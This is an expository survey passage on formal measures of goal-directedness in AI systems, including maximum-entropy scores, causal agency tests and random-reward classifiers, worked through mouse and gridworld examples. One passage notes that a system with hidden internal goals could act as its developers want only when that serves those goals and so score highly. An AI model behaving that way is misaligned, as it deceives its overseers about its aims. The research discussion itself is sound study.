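When a system makes a series of decisions, the measure uses *causal entropy*, which adds up the entropy of each action given what the system knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of the whole trajectory is unsuitable because it includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. In their example, an agent can take a long, safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the same reward and half the time to −100. A simpler formula, valid only when actions have deterministic outcomes, treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, with a penalty of ln 2 nats. If the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough, this formula predicts that it will take the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected reward.

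To find the soft-optimal policy, a computer works backwards from the last decision by *soft value iteration*. The soft value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the state it leads to. The soft value of a state is

(1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × soft value of each action).

The formula is a smoothed version of the maximum over action values that ordinary planning would use here. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process has exactly one maximum-entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that the policy has this soft-optimal form.

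Suppose the cheese is two squares away and the mouse has two moves, each towards or away from it, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. If the first move is away from the cheese, the mouse can no longer reach it, so both second moves are worth the same and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the first move is towards the cheese, the model gives a second move towards it a probability of *e*^β/(*e*^β + 1). Working back from the second move to the first gives a first move towards the cheese a probability of (*e*^β + 1)/(*e*^β + 3).

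For a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is *e*^β = 12. The model gives the correct first move a probability of 13/15, or 87%, and the correct second move a probability of 12/13, or 92%, if the first was correct. It predicts fewer mistakes at the second move because more depends on it, since a mouse that gets the first move right can still miss the cheese by getting the second wrong. In the error model of Orseau and colleagues, the error rate is the same regardless of a mistake's consequences.

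This mouse scores 0.67 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. The mouse with one decision succeeded just as often but scored only 0.19. The scores differ because a mouse moving at random would get the cheese half the time when one move is enough, but only a quarter of the time when it takes two.

### The score does not show the direction of the goal

When the observer does not know the goal, the score for a family of candidate utility functions is the highest score of any function in it. The observer can also define the family by naming target variables, in which case it contains every utility function of those variables. Adding goals to a family can therefore raise its score but never lower it, even if the added goals fit badly.

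Suppose the only target variable is T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function of T assigns a number to each outcome, so there are infinitely many. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when *a*U + *b* replaces U, for any number *b* and any *a* other than zero, so most of these functions are equivalent. The score doesn't change because a policy is the most random one with expected utility *u* under U exactly when it is the most random one with expected utility *au* + *b* under *a*U + *b*, so both functions have the same set of predictors. This leaves, as they put it, effectively three utility functions: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours not getting it, and one that is indifferent.

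The theorem reduces the three to two, because *a* can be negative. Multiplying by −1 turns a liking for the cheese into an aversion to it, so both must have the same score, which is 0.19 for the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. A mouse that likes the cheese with rationality parameter β = ln 2 behaves exactly like one that dislikes it with β = −ln 2, and the measure allows negative β because it covers levels of success below chance. A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19 for T. The family's score therefore measures how goal-directed the mouse is, but not whether it is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

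MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this property and think it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility function is an accident. For readers who would rather call a system that works against a utility function negatively goal-directed, they offer a signed variant, which multiplies the score by +1 if the policy has a higher expected utility than random behaviour and by −1 if it has a lower one. The mouse then scores +0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese and −0.19 for the goal of avoiding it. The maximum over the family is still 0.19, but now only the functions that favour getting the cheese attain it. Unlike the unsigned score, the signed score changes when *a* is negative. They use the unsigned version throughout for simplicity.

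A mouse that is mistaken about its surroundings can get a negative score for something it wants. For example, a mouse that wants the cheese but misjudges the direction of the smell, and so always runs the wrong way, has a signed score of −0.69 for the cheese. A mouse that hates cheese and judges the direction correctly has the same score. Dennett's strategy attributes both beliefs and desires to a system, whereas this measure adds only a utility function and derives its predictions from the actual environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's internal model of the world and its actual environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals.

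### Bounds and intermediate goals

The score is never negative, because random behaviour is always one of the maximum-entropy policies and the best predictor does at least as well as that one. A system that acts at random scores exactly zero. No prediction can be better than certain, so the score cannot exceed the sum of ln |D| over all decisions. This maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between left and right, and 13.9 nats for ten choices among four moves. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function, or the only worst one. Larger tasks allow higher scores, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

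A system also scores zero for anything it cannot affect. If no chain of arrows leads from its decisions to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is to choose uniformly. The score therefore depends on which variables the model includes. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make the same point with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

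Another theorem covers variables that lie between a system's decisions and the target variables. If these intermediate variables *screen off* the targets from the decisions, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the targets. Screening off means that once the intermediate values are known, the decisions carry no further information about the targets.

To prove this, take any utility function of the target *t* and give each intermediate value *m* the average utility of what follows from it:

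V(*m*) = Σ P(*t* | *m*) × U(*t*), summed over *t*.

Because of the screening off, the probabilities P(*t* | *m*) do not depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under V as under U, and the two functions have the same maximum-entropy policies. Every predictor that the observer could use for the targets is thus also available for the intermediate variables, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. (The published proof at one point prints this inclusion the wrong way round, but the argument supports the theorem.)

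According to MacDermott and colleagues, this means an observer does not have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness. A system steering towards some state of the world next week must also look goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow.

The screening condition is essential. In the example with one decision, the mouse's final side comes between its move and whether it gets the cheese, but the cheese's position influences both the move and the result. A perfect mouse ends up on each side half the time, so for any utility function of the side alone, it does no better than chance and scores zero, although its score for the cheese is 0.69. If the intermediate variables include both the mouse's position and the cheese's, the condition holds and the score is again 0.69. For the same reason, the target variables for a system that follows instructions need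 to include the instruction.

MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate goals in this theorem *pseudo-terminal*, because in such cases a system that wants something as a means behaves just like one that wants it for its own sake. This ambiguity can hide misaligned goals in an AI system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with such internal goals could behave as its developers want when this happens to serve those goals. It could then score highly for the developers' goal.

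### Computing the score

To find the best β for a known utility function, a program starts from some value and improves it in small steps. The direction of each step depends on a simple difference:

expected utility of the system − expected utility of the soft-optimal policy at the current β.

If the system does better than the model, the model is not rational enough and β goes up. If the system does worse, β goes down.

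In the example with one decision, the soft-optimal policy's expected utility at β = 0 is 0 and the mouse's is 0.6. Adding the full difference to β raises it to 0.6, where the policy's expected utility is 0.537. The next two steps are 0.063 and 0.020, and β approaches ln 2, or 0.693. Prediction quality has only one peak as β varies, so this procedure cannot stop at the wrong one. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score still converges to 0.69.

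When the goal is unknown, the program adjusts the utility function at the same time. The function might be a neural network that takes a state and returns a number, with its weights as the adjustable parameters. In the simplest case, the parameters are the values of the individual squares. When β is positive, the program raises the value of squares that the system visits more often than the model does, and lowers the value of those it visits less often. Gleave and Toyer derive the gradient in Ziebart's method as this same difference between observed and predicted behaviour. For the maximum-entropy score, the exact gradient also contains a factor of β, which the published algorithm leaves out. Leaving it out changes only the size of the step when β is positive, but reverses the step's direction when β is negative.

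This search gives only a lower bound on the true score. The true score is the maximum over all combinations of a utility function and a β, so no combination the program finds can exceed it. The result may well be too low, because with a neural network the quality of the prediction can have many peaks, and the program may settle on a low one. The network may also be unable to represent the best utility function of the target variables. A high result is therefore good evidence of goal-directedness with respect to those variables, but a low one may only mean that the search failed. In a large environment, the program would have to estimate the soft values and expected utilities from samples, which would make even the lower bound approximate.

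The program does not need the causal diagram, but it must be able to run its own policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the algorithm only in a small gridworld, and they warn that the computation may be intractable for systems with many variables.

### Ties between optimal policies

A reader of the paper objected that the claim about the maximum depends heavily on there being only one optimal policy, and doubted whether the score falls smoothly for nearly optimal policies. MacDermott agreed that the optimal policy is often not unique but defended how the measure handles this. He replied that following the only optimal policy is strong evidence of goal-directedness, while following one of many is weaker evidence because it could more easily happen by accident. If a utility function gives everything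 the same value, every policy is optimal, and nobody would want to call them all maximally goal-directed.

The pen of nine squares shows how much ties can matter. A mouse starts in the bottom left corner and has four moves to reach the cheese in the top right. Six of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of moves succeed. A mouse that always succeeds scores ln(256/6) = 3.75 nats, about two thirds of the maximum of 5.55, even if it takes the same route every time. If the cheese is in the bottom right corner and the mouse has two moves, only one of the 16 sequences succeeds, and a perfect mouse scores the full ln 16 = 2.77. Dividing a score by its maximum would therefore not measure only how well a system pursues its goal, because the result would also depend on how many ways there are to reach the goal.

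MacDermott recalled, without having checked a proof, that the score rises with expected utility for policies that do better than chance. This follows from the formulas for Markov decision processes, in which the score increases with expected utility at a rate equal to the best β, which is positive for these policies. A nearly optimal policy also scores nearly as high as an optimal one.

### Missing cheese and black holes

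Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure on some odd cases. In the first, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then optimal, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

The theorem about influence gives the opposite answer. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its score for getting cheese is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could have in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but none of them is goal-directed to a positive degree, because the score measures evidence in nats, and zero nats means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. Their reply would be a problem only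 for a version that divided each score by the highest one attainable in the environment, which here would mean dividing zero by zero.

Their second case replaces the mouse with a stone that wants cheese but cannot move. They accept that the theorem may already cover this case. The upper bound gives the same answer directly, since a system with only one option has a maximum score of ln 1 = 0.

In their third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whether it goes left or right. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem helps here depends on how one formalises the situation and on what it means to affect a utility function. As stated, the theorem requires that no chain of arrows lead from the decision to the utility, and an observer might well draw an arrow from the mouse's move to where it ends up. But the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected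 utility. If the target variable is whether the mouse falls into the hole, that condition holds with or without the arrow, so the score is zero.

The result changes if the target variable also records the side from which the mouse falls in. A mouse that always goes left then scores 0.69 nats, because a preference for falling in from the left predicts its move perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the result depends on how the observer describes the situation, but the measure gives a definite and reasonable answer under each description. The measure cannot detect that a mouse wants to fall into the black hole, because the mouse will fall in whatever it does and so has no reason to prefer one move to another. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of limit and note that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean that a system has no goal.

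## Gridworld results and the test of changed environments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy score in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns from a public suite of test environments. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, so the agent has to go around it through the lower rows. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move. The agent receives a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

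Each policy received two scores. The known-goal score measures how well the environment's own reward predicts the policy. The family score measures the same thing for the best utility function that a search found among those a small neural network can represent. The network has one hidden layer of 256 units and takes only the state as input, so no candidate goal can depend on the agent's own moves.

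### Policies with more and more mistakes

One experiment added mistakes to an optimal policy by making the agent move at random with probability ε. The table gives some of the scores, in nats.

| ε | Known-goal score | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should. Some of the fall is unavoidable whatever the goal. If one of four moves is best, an agent with ε = 0.1 makes that move 92.5% of the time, and even an observer who knew the policy exactly could predict its moves only 1.04 nats per step better than chance. This limit drops to 0.31 nats at ε = 0.5 and 0.014 nats at ε = 0.9. The tiny rise at the bottom of the middle column may occur because the score is unsigned, so a policy that earns slightly less than random behaviour also scores above zero.

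For every ε up to 0.5, the family score is 11 to 15 times the known-goal score. It should be at least as high, because the environment's reward is a function of the state. MacDermott and colleagues do not explain why the gap is so large, but part of the reason is probably the kind of mistake they added. A soft-optimal model assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas these agents err as often beside the cliff as in the open. Accounting for the mistakes beside the cliff requires a low β, which makes the model's predictions worse everywhere else. A fitted utility function can give the cliff a value only slightly below that of other squares, so that the model assigns those mistakes a higher probability.

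Every policy in this experiment mixed goal pursuit with random moves, so the results show that noise lowers the score, but not that the score can distinguish goal pursuit from habit. Testing that would require something like the circling and wall-following paths that Orseau and colleagues used with their balloons.

### Larger goals

In another experiment, all the policies were optimal and the size of the goal varied. The goal region covered one, two, three or four squares along both the top row and the right-hand column, counting from the top-right corner. The family scores are averages over several searches, each starting from different random weights.

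| Length of goal region | Known-goal score | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score drops by more than half between lengths 1 and 3. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of policies that do well on an easier goal. The agent's moves once it reaches the corner illustrate this, assuming that it stays in place when it pushes against a wall. If the corner is the only goal square, two of the four moves keep the agent there, and the reward predicts each move 0.69 nats better than chance. If the squares next to the corner also count, all four moves keep the agent inside the goal region, and the reward predicts its move from the corner no better than chance.

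The family score hardly changes. According to MacDermott and colleagues, this is because an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicts it better than the full region does. The policy does equally well on both goals, but fewer other policies do as well on the narrower one. Their maps of where the policy spends its time support this explanation, showing that it stays in the same area even when the goal region is largest.

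The same effect appears in the pen of nine squares. A mouse has four moves to get from the bottom left to the cheese in the top right, and it always goes right, right, up, up. Its score for the cheese is 3.75 nats, because five other routes are just as quick. If the utility function instead gives 10 to the cheese's square and 1 to the bottom right corner, the mouse's route is the only optimal one, because none of the other five passes through that corner. Its score then rises to the maximum of 5.55 nats. The mouse's habit of going right first doesn't affect its score for the cheese alone, but a search over a family of goals can raise the score by finding a goal that rewards the habit.

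A high family score is therefore good evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour, but the best-fitting goal may not be the one that produced it. In CliffWorld the experimenters knew the real goal because they had computed the policies from it, but an observer with only the policy would have inferred the narrower goal.

At length 1 in the table, the family score is 3.5 nats below the known-goal score. The family includes the environment's reward, so its true maximum must be at least as high as the known-goal score. The search gives only a lower bound on that maximum, and here it evidently did not reach it. The runs also varied much more at this length than at the others. Since each run gives a lower bound, the highest result would be a better estimate than the average.

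The known-goal score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step, although MacDermott and colleagues say it decreases as the task gets easier. Chance cannot explain the rise, because the known-goal calculation has no random element. A longer region may change which goal square is nearest, and therefore the route. If fewer moves tie for best along the new route, the score can rise even though the goal is easier to reach.

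### Situations that never come up

The score depends only on the situations a policy actually reaches. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores. For example, a mouse might enter a pen with two wings and turn left. In the left wing, it makes twenty choices between left and right and goes to the cheese every time. In the right wing, it would make twenty such choices at random. A second mouse has the same policy, except that it turns right at the entrance. The first mouse's twenty choices contribute 13.9 nats to its score, but the second mouse cannot score more than 0.69, all of it from the turn at the entrance. More choices in each wing would widen the gap.

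Behaviour can also fit a goal by accident. Suppose a mouse always turns right, wherever the cheese is, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse scores 0.37 nats for the goal of getting the cheese, nearly twice the 0.19 of a mouse that follows the smell and errs 20% of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on each side equally often, the first mouse's score falls to zero, while the second mouse's stays the same.

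MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour well only in one set of circumstances, perhaps because they are correlated with the true goal. Interventions would also answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about how finely to specify a goal, such as whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would go for cheese in a different grid. An experimenter can find out by swapping the cheese or moving the mouse, though there will always be a finer distinction left to test.

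### Systems that would act differently

Under the causal criterion of Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone altered the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

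The two approaches can therefore give opposite results. The optimal policies in CliffWorld are fixed rules that assign a move to each square. If the cliff moved, they would send the agent over it, so they are not agents by the causal criterion, even though one of them scores 37.8 nats. The program that computed them would count as an agent, because it would have computed different moves if the cliff had been different.

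### Finding the decision and the goal by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the criterion into a procedure by giving every ordinary variable in a causal model a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but because of ice, it has only a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

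The mouse does not see the cheese before choosing. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the cheese's chance of being on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should go left. The same happens if the ice instead changes so that the mouse slips three times in four. If both changes happen together, right is the better choice again.

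A change to a mechanism must last long enough for the system to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse into the grid many times. The experimenter makes a change that applies to every trial, waits until the mouse has finished learning, and then observes its new decision rule. Moving the cheese in one later trial would change only an ordinary variable, and the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

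The experimenter first finds out which variables affect which others. For each ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse's model has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two settings, this could take 480 comparisons, although Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist. In the finished diagram, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right both have arrows to the mouse's decision rule.

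Next, the experimenter cuts off each variable's effects to find out which of these arrows reflect something the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so the ice matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model to cut off, so the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is likely to be. It stops only when its choice no longer affects its position. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that behaves this way *terminal*. The variable at its receiving end is a decision, and the variable at its source is a utility.

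The experimenter therefore learns the mouse's goal without a list of candidate utility functions, as long as the model includes the right variable. The method can also reveal influence that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of its users' original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would probably fit such a model to data on how past users reacted to recommendations. If people began to react differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the program would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

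Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely. When an assumption fails, the diagram can be wrong. For instance, the procedure identifies a person and a robot assistant with the same utility as a single agent. The result also depends on the choice of variables. If the model leaves out the variable an agent values, the procedure labels that variable's direct causes as utilities instead.

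### A verdict or a degree

MacDermott and colleagues object that this procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. One mouse on the ice might always choose the better side, and another might choose it four times in five. Both change their decision rules when the cheese's likely position changes, so the procedure draws the same arrows for both. The maximum-entropy score is 0.69 nats for the first mouse and 0.19 for the second.

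The idea of repeated trials partly answers their other objection, that the procedure finds an agent only if the model includes mechanism variables. A mechanism is then whatever stays the same from one trial to the next. But the observer still has to decide how long a trial lasts. If the cheese changes sides once a day, its side is a mechanism in one-minute trials but an ordinary variable in month-long trials.

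Adaptation could be a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, for instance by the reward it loses when its environment changes. Two further measures are the range of environmental changes it can adapt to and the range of new goals it can take on. A system may score high on one of these four measures and low on another. A species that grows thicker fur over thousands of years and a person who puts on a coat both end up warm, but the person adapts much faster.

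### What a score across environments would need

The obvious compromise is to calculate the maximum-entropy score in both the original and changed environments. MacDermott and colleagues leave this to future work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published it.

Averaging the scores from separate environments would not be enough to distinguish a system that adapts from one that doesn't. In the example of the mouse on the ice, suppose the mouse always chooses right. When the cheese is probably on the right, this is the only optimal policy, and the mouse scores 0.69 nats. When the cheese is probably on the left, it is the single worst policy, but the mouse scores 0.69 again because the score is unsigned. A mouse that adapts also scores 0.69 in both environments, so the two mice have the same average.

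The difference appears if a single utility function and a single β have to predict the mouse in both environments. If a model based on the cheese gives "right" a probability of *r* in one environment, it must give it 1 − *r* in the other. For the stubborn mouse, the average improvement on chance is

½ ln *r* + ½ ln(1 − *r*) + ln 2.

This is never above zero, and it equals zero when *r* = ½, so the stubborn mouse scores zero for the cheese. The adaptable mouse still scores 0.69.

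But the stubborn mouse might simply like the right-hand square. That goal predicts its choice perfectly wherever the cheese is, and a family of goals that includes it would give the mouse 0.69 nats. Moving the cheese therefore rules out one goal without showing that the mouse has none. To test for a preference for the right-hand square, the experimenter has to change what the mouse's choices do, for example by making it slip three times in four. A mouse that wanted to be on the right would now choose left. Slipping this often reverses any preference between the two choices that depends only on where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese. If the observer gives the normal and reversed versions equal weight, a mouse that makes the same choice in both scores zero for every such goal. Only a goal that refers to the choice itself would still fit, and the observer can leave such goals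 out of the family.

The candidate goals must also carry over from one environment to another. The CliffWorld family would not work, because a function of the agent's square cannot represent a goal square that moves. Someone would have to choose which changes to test and how to weight them, and the score would depend on those choices as well as on the family of candidate goals. The system also needs a way to notice the changes. A mouse that has not yet learned about the new ice may keep going right because it still wants the cheese.

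An observer also could not avoid the experiments by predicting the system's behaviour from existing records. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical program that chooses between two treatments. Among the patients it has learned from, treatment A succeeds in 40% of cases and treatment B in 60%. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two models of the disease fit all the data equally well. Under one, A would succeed in 20% of these new patients and B in 80%. Under the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the program has learned cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

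This holds even though the observer in the example knows the program's goal and assumes that the program always chooses optimally. When the goal is unknown too, there is more room for error. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out an action in advance. This is more likely when the change sets a variable to a value that was already common in the data.

The closest thing to such a test so far assumes that the goal is known. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also reflected, rotated or transposed the grids it gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, so it was not simply favouring one direction or corner.

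They also tested the model in grids where it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Kenton and colleagues distinguish means from ends in a similar way, by cutting the link between them and checking whether the behaviour persists, as it occasionally did here. In grids with two equally short paths, the model collected a useless key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. That suggests a pull towards keys, though the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also reported how often the model took the same path with no key on it.

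## Comparing policies drawn from random goals with policies drawn at random

The maximum-entropy score depends on the one goal that predicts a system best. Xu and Rivera start from the other end. They draw a reward function at random, work out a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it, and ask how often this procedure would produce the policy they are interested in. The score of a policy π is

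G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

The denominator comes from choosing an action at random in each state, which gives every policy the same probability, one divided by the number of policies. The numerator comes from random goals, with each reward drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A policy scores 1 if random goals lead to it as often as random actions do, and 0 if random goals never lead to it. The average score over all policies is always 1.

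Xu and Rivera reason that a goal-directed policy should be good for many reward functions, because a system that selects actions by their consequences could serve many ends. Their method does not require finding the system's own goal. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (dx26, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method, under the name "coherence", on the forum LessWrong in March 2024.

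### A system that can stay or move

In a simple example, a system has two states, A and B, and can either stay where it is or move to the other state. It has four policies: settle in A (stay at A, move from B), settle in B, always stay, and always move. Drawing a policy at random gives each a probability of 1/4.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The best policy is then to settle in whichever state has the higher reward. This is A or B with probability 1/2 each, so settling in A and settling in B both score 2. A system that always stays would remain in the worse state if it started there, and one that always moves would spend half its time there. Neither policy is ever optimal, so both score 0.

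If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, there are four random rewards instead of two, and any of the four policies can be optimal. If the rewards for moving are high in both states, the system should always move. If the rewards for staying are nearly equal in the two states and the rewards for moving are low, it should always stay. The middle column of the table gives the scores when each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. In the last column, only one of the four state-action pairs, picked at random, has a reward.

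| Policy | Rewards on states | Rewards on state-action pairs | One rewarded pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Settle in B | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Always move | 0 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Always moving goes from impossible to slightly more common than chance because the observer now also allows goals that value a move for its own sake. The system and its surroundings are the same. The scores also depend on the discount. If only the immediate reward counted, the best action in each state would be a separate coin toss, and all four policies in the middle column would score exactly 1. This fits Xu and Rivera's argument that short-sighted policies will tend to have low scores.

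### Sparse rewards

To give less weight to reward functions tailored to a particular policy, Xu and Rivera propose a second version in which only some states or transitions are rewarded and the rest have zero or nearly zero reward. Such a function is simpler because it takes fewer numbers to write down. Xu and Rivera also expect it to favour far-sighted policies, since the system may have to cross many unrewarded states to reach a rewarded one.

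Suppose the goal in the pen of nine squares is one square drawn at random, and the mouse goes right and then up to the cheese in the top right corner. Two moves are equally good on five of the squares, so 2⁵ = 32 policies are optimal for the cheese. The chance of drawing this goal and then this policy is 1/9 × 1/32 = 1/288, compared with 1/262,144 for drawing the policy at random from all policies. The mouse's score is the ratio of these probabilities, about 910, or 6.8 nats on a logarithmic scale. If the observer knew the goal was the cheese, the score would be 9.0 nats. The difference is ln 9, the same penalty for not knowing the goal as in the agents-versus-devices test.

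A mouse that circles the outer squares correctly scores 0. But a mouse that heads for the cheese from every square except one, where it takes a wrong turn, also scores 0. To allow for imperfect agents, Xu and Rivera add a step in which they draw a tolerance ε at random and accept policies whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

Sparse rewards do not always favour foresight, though. In the last column of the table, always moving has the highest score. Always staying scores 0.5 because, when the single reward is negative, the system only has to avoid one action. Xu and Rivera also use the ratio of the sparse probability to the dense one as a score. That ratio is about 4.3 for always staying, 1.3 for always moving and 0.7 for settling in one state, so it ranks the most inert of the four policies as the most goal-directed. A single rewarded action is an extreme case, but it shows that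 this ratio can be high because a policy is hard to explain by dense rewards.

### From the ratio to a classifier's odds

With ten states and four actions there are already 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, far too many to estimate each one's probability by counting. Xu and Rivera get round this with a coin. On heads they draw a policy by way of a random reward function, and on tails they draw one blindly. They then train a classifier to guess from the policy how the coin landed. If *p* is the probability of heads given the policy, Bayes' rule gives

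*p* = P(π | random reward function) / (P(π | random reward function) + P(π | random policy)).

The coin's probabilities of 1/2 cancel, and dividing *p* by 1 − *p* gives G(π), so the classifier's odds equal the score. With rewards on states, a policy that settles in A has *p* = 2/3 and odds of 2 to 1. The agents-versus-devices posterior uses the same step, with devices in place of policies drawn at random.

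A classifier's accuracy is different from the score. In the two-state example, even the best possible classifier would be right only 75% of the time, because half of the blindly drawn policies also settle in one state. The classifier's odds equal G(π) only if it uses all the relevant information about the policy and its environment. If it receives only a few summary features, its odds measure how much more common those features are under random goals, and two policies with the same features get the same score even if they differ in other ways.

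### Ten thousand generated decision processes

For their main test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic Markov decision processes, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.9. In every state, at least one action left the state unchanged. They gave half of the processes sparse random rewards and solved for optimal policies, and they gave the other half random policies. Then they trained two kinds of classifier, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to tell the halves apart.

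The best predictor was the number of states in which the policy stays permanently. Policies from random rewards did this less often, probably because a policy drawn at random stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas an optimal one needs to do so only where the reward is worth staying for. The next best predictor was the number of states within one step of those the policy visits, which was higher for policies from random rewards. The time the policy takes to enter a repeating loop and the length of that loop came third. Combining features added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the accuracy, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

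Xu and Rivera connect these features with earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to keep options available. This connection is reasonable evidence that the score measures something relevant. But the features depend on how the experimenters built the environments. When the experimenters made the transitions random instead, the optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions were spread almost evenly, and the most common policy came up between one and three times. If those environments also had a million policies, a policy with a score of 100 would come up only about once in 10,000 draws, so the test could have missed fairly large differences.

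The classifiers could not separate sparse from dense rewards in these small environments. The number of rewarded transitions varied uniformly from one to all of them, so on average about half still had a reward, and the contrast may have been too weak to detect.

### Taxi drivers

In the appendix, Xu and Rivera used Taxi, a small game with 500 states and 6 actions in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drop them at the right place. They could no longer sample optimal policies exactly, so they trained policies by trial and error, 50 with rewards on 1% of the states and 50 with rewards on all of them. Classifiers that took the game's layout into account could tell the two groups apart, with a test loss below 0.2 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

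To find out what the classifiers had learned, they then gave them policies whose goal-directedness seemed clear beforehand. Several of these checks failed. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in competent policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. They next swapped the actions in pairs, which in Taxi exchanges north with south and east with west. The ratings still did not change, even though a taxi that had been driving towards its passenger would now drive away. The classifiers also rated policies altered to stay put less often as further from blind choice than the competent policies they came from. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were responding to something like how often a policy stays in one place, and call these experiments inconclusive.

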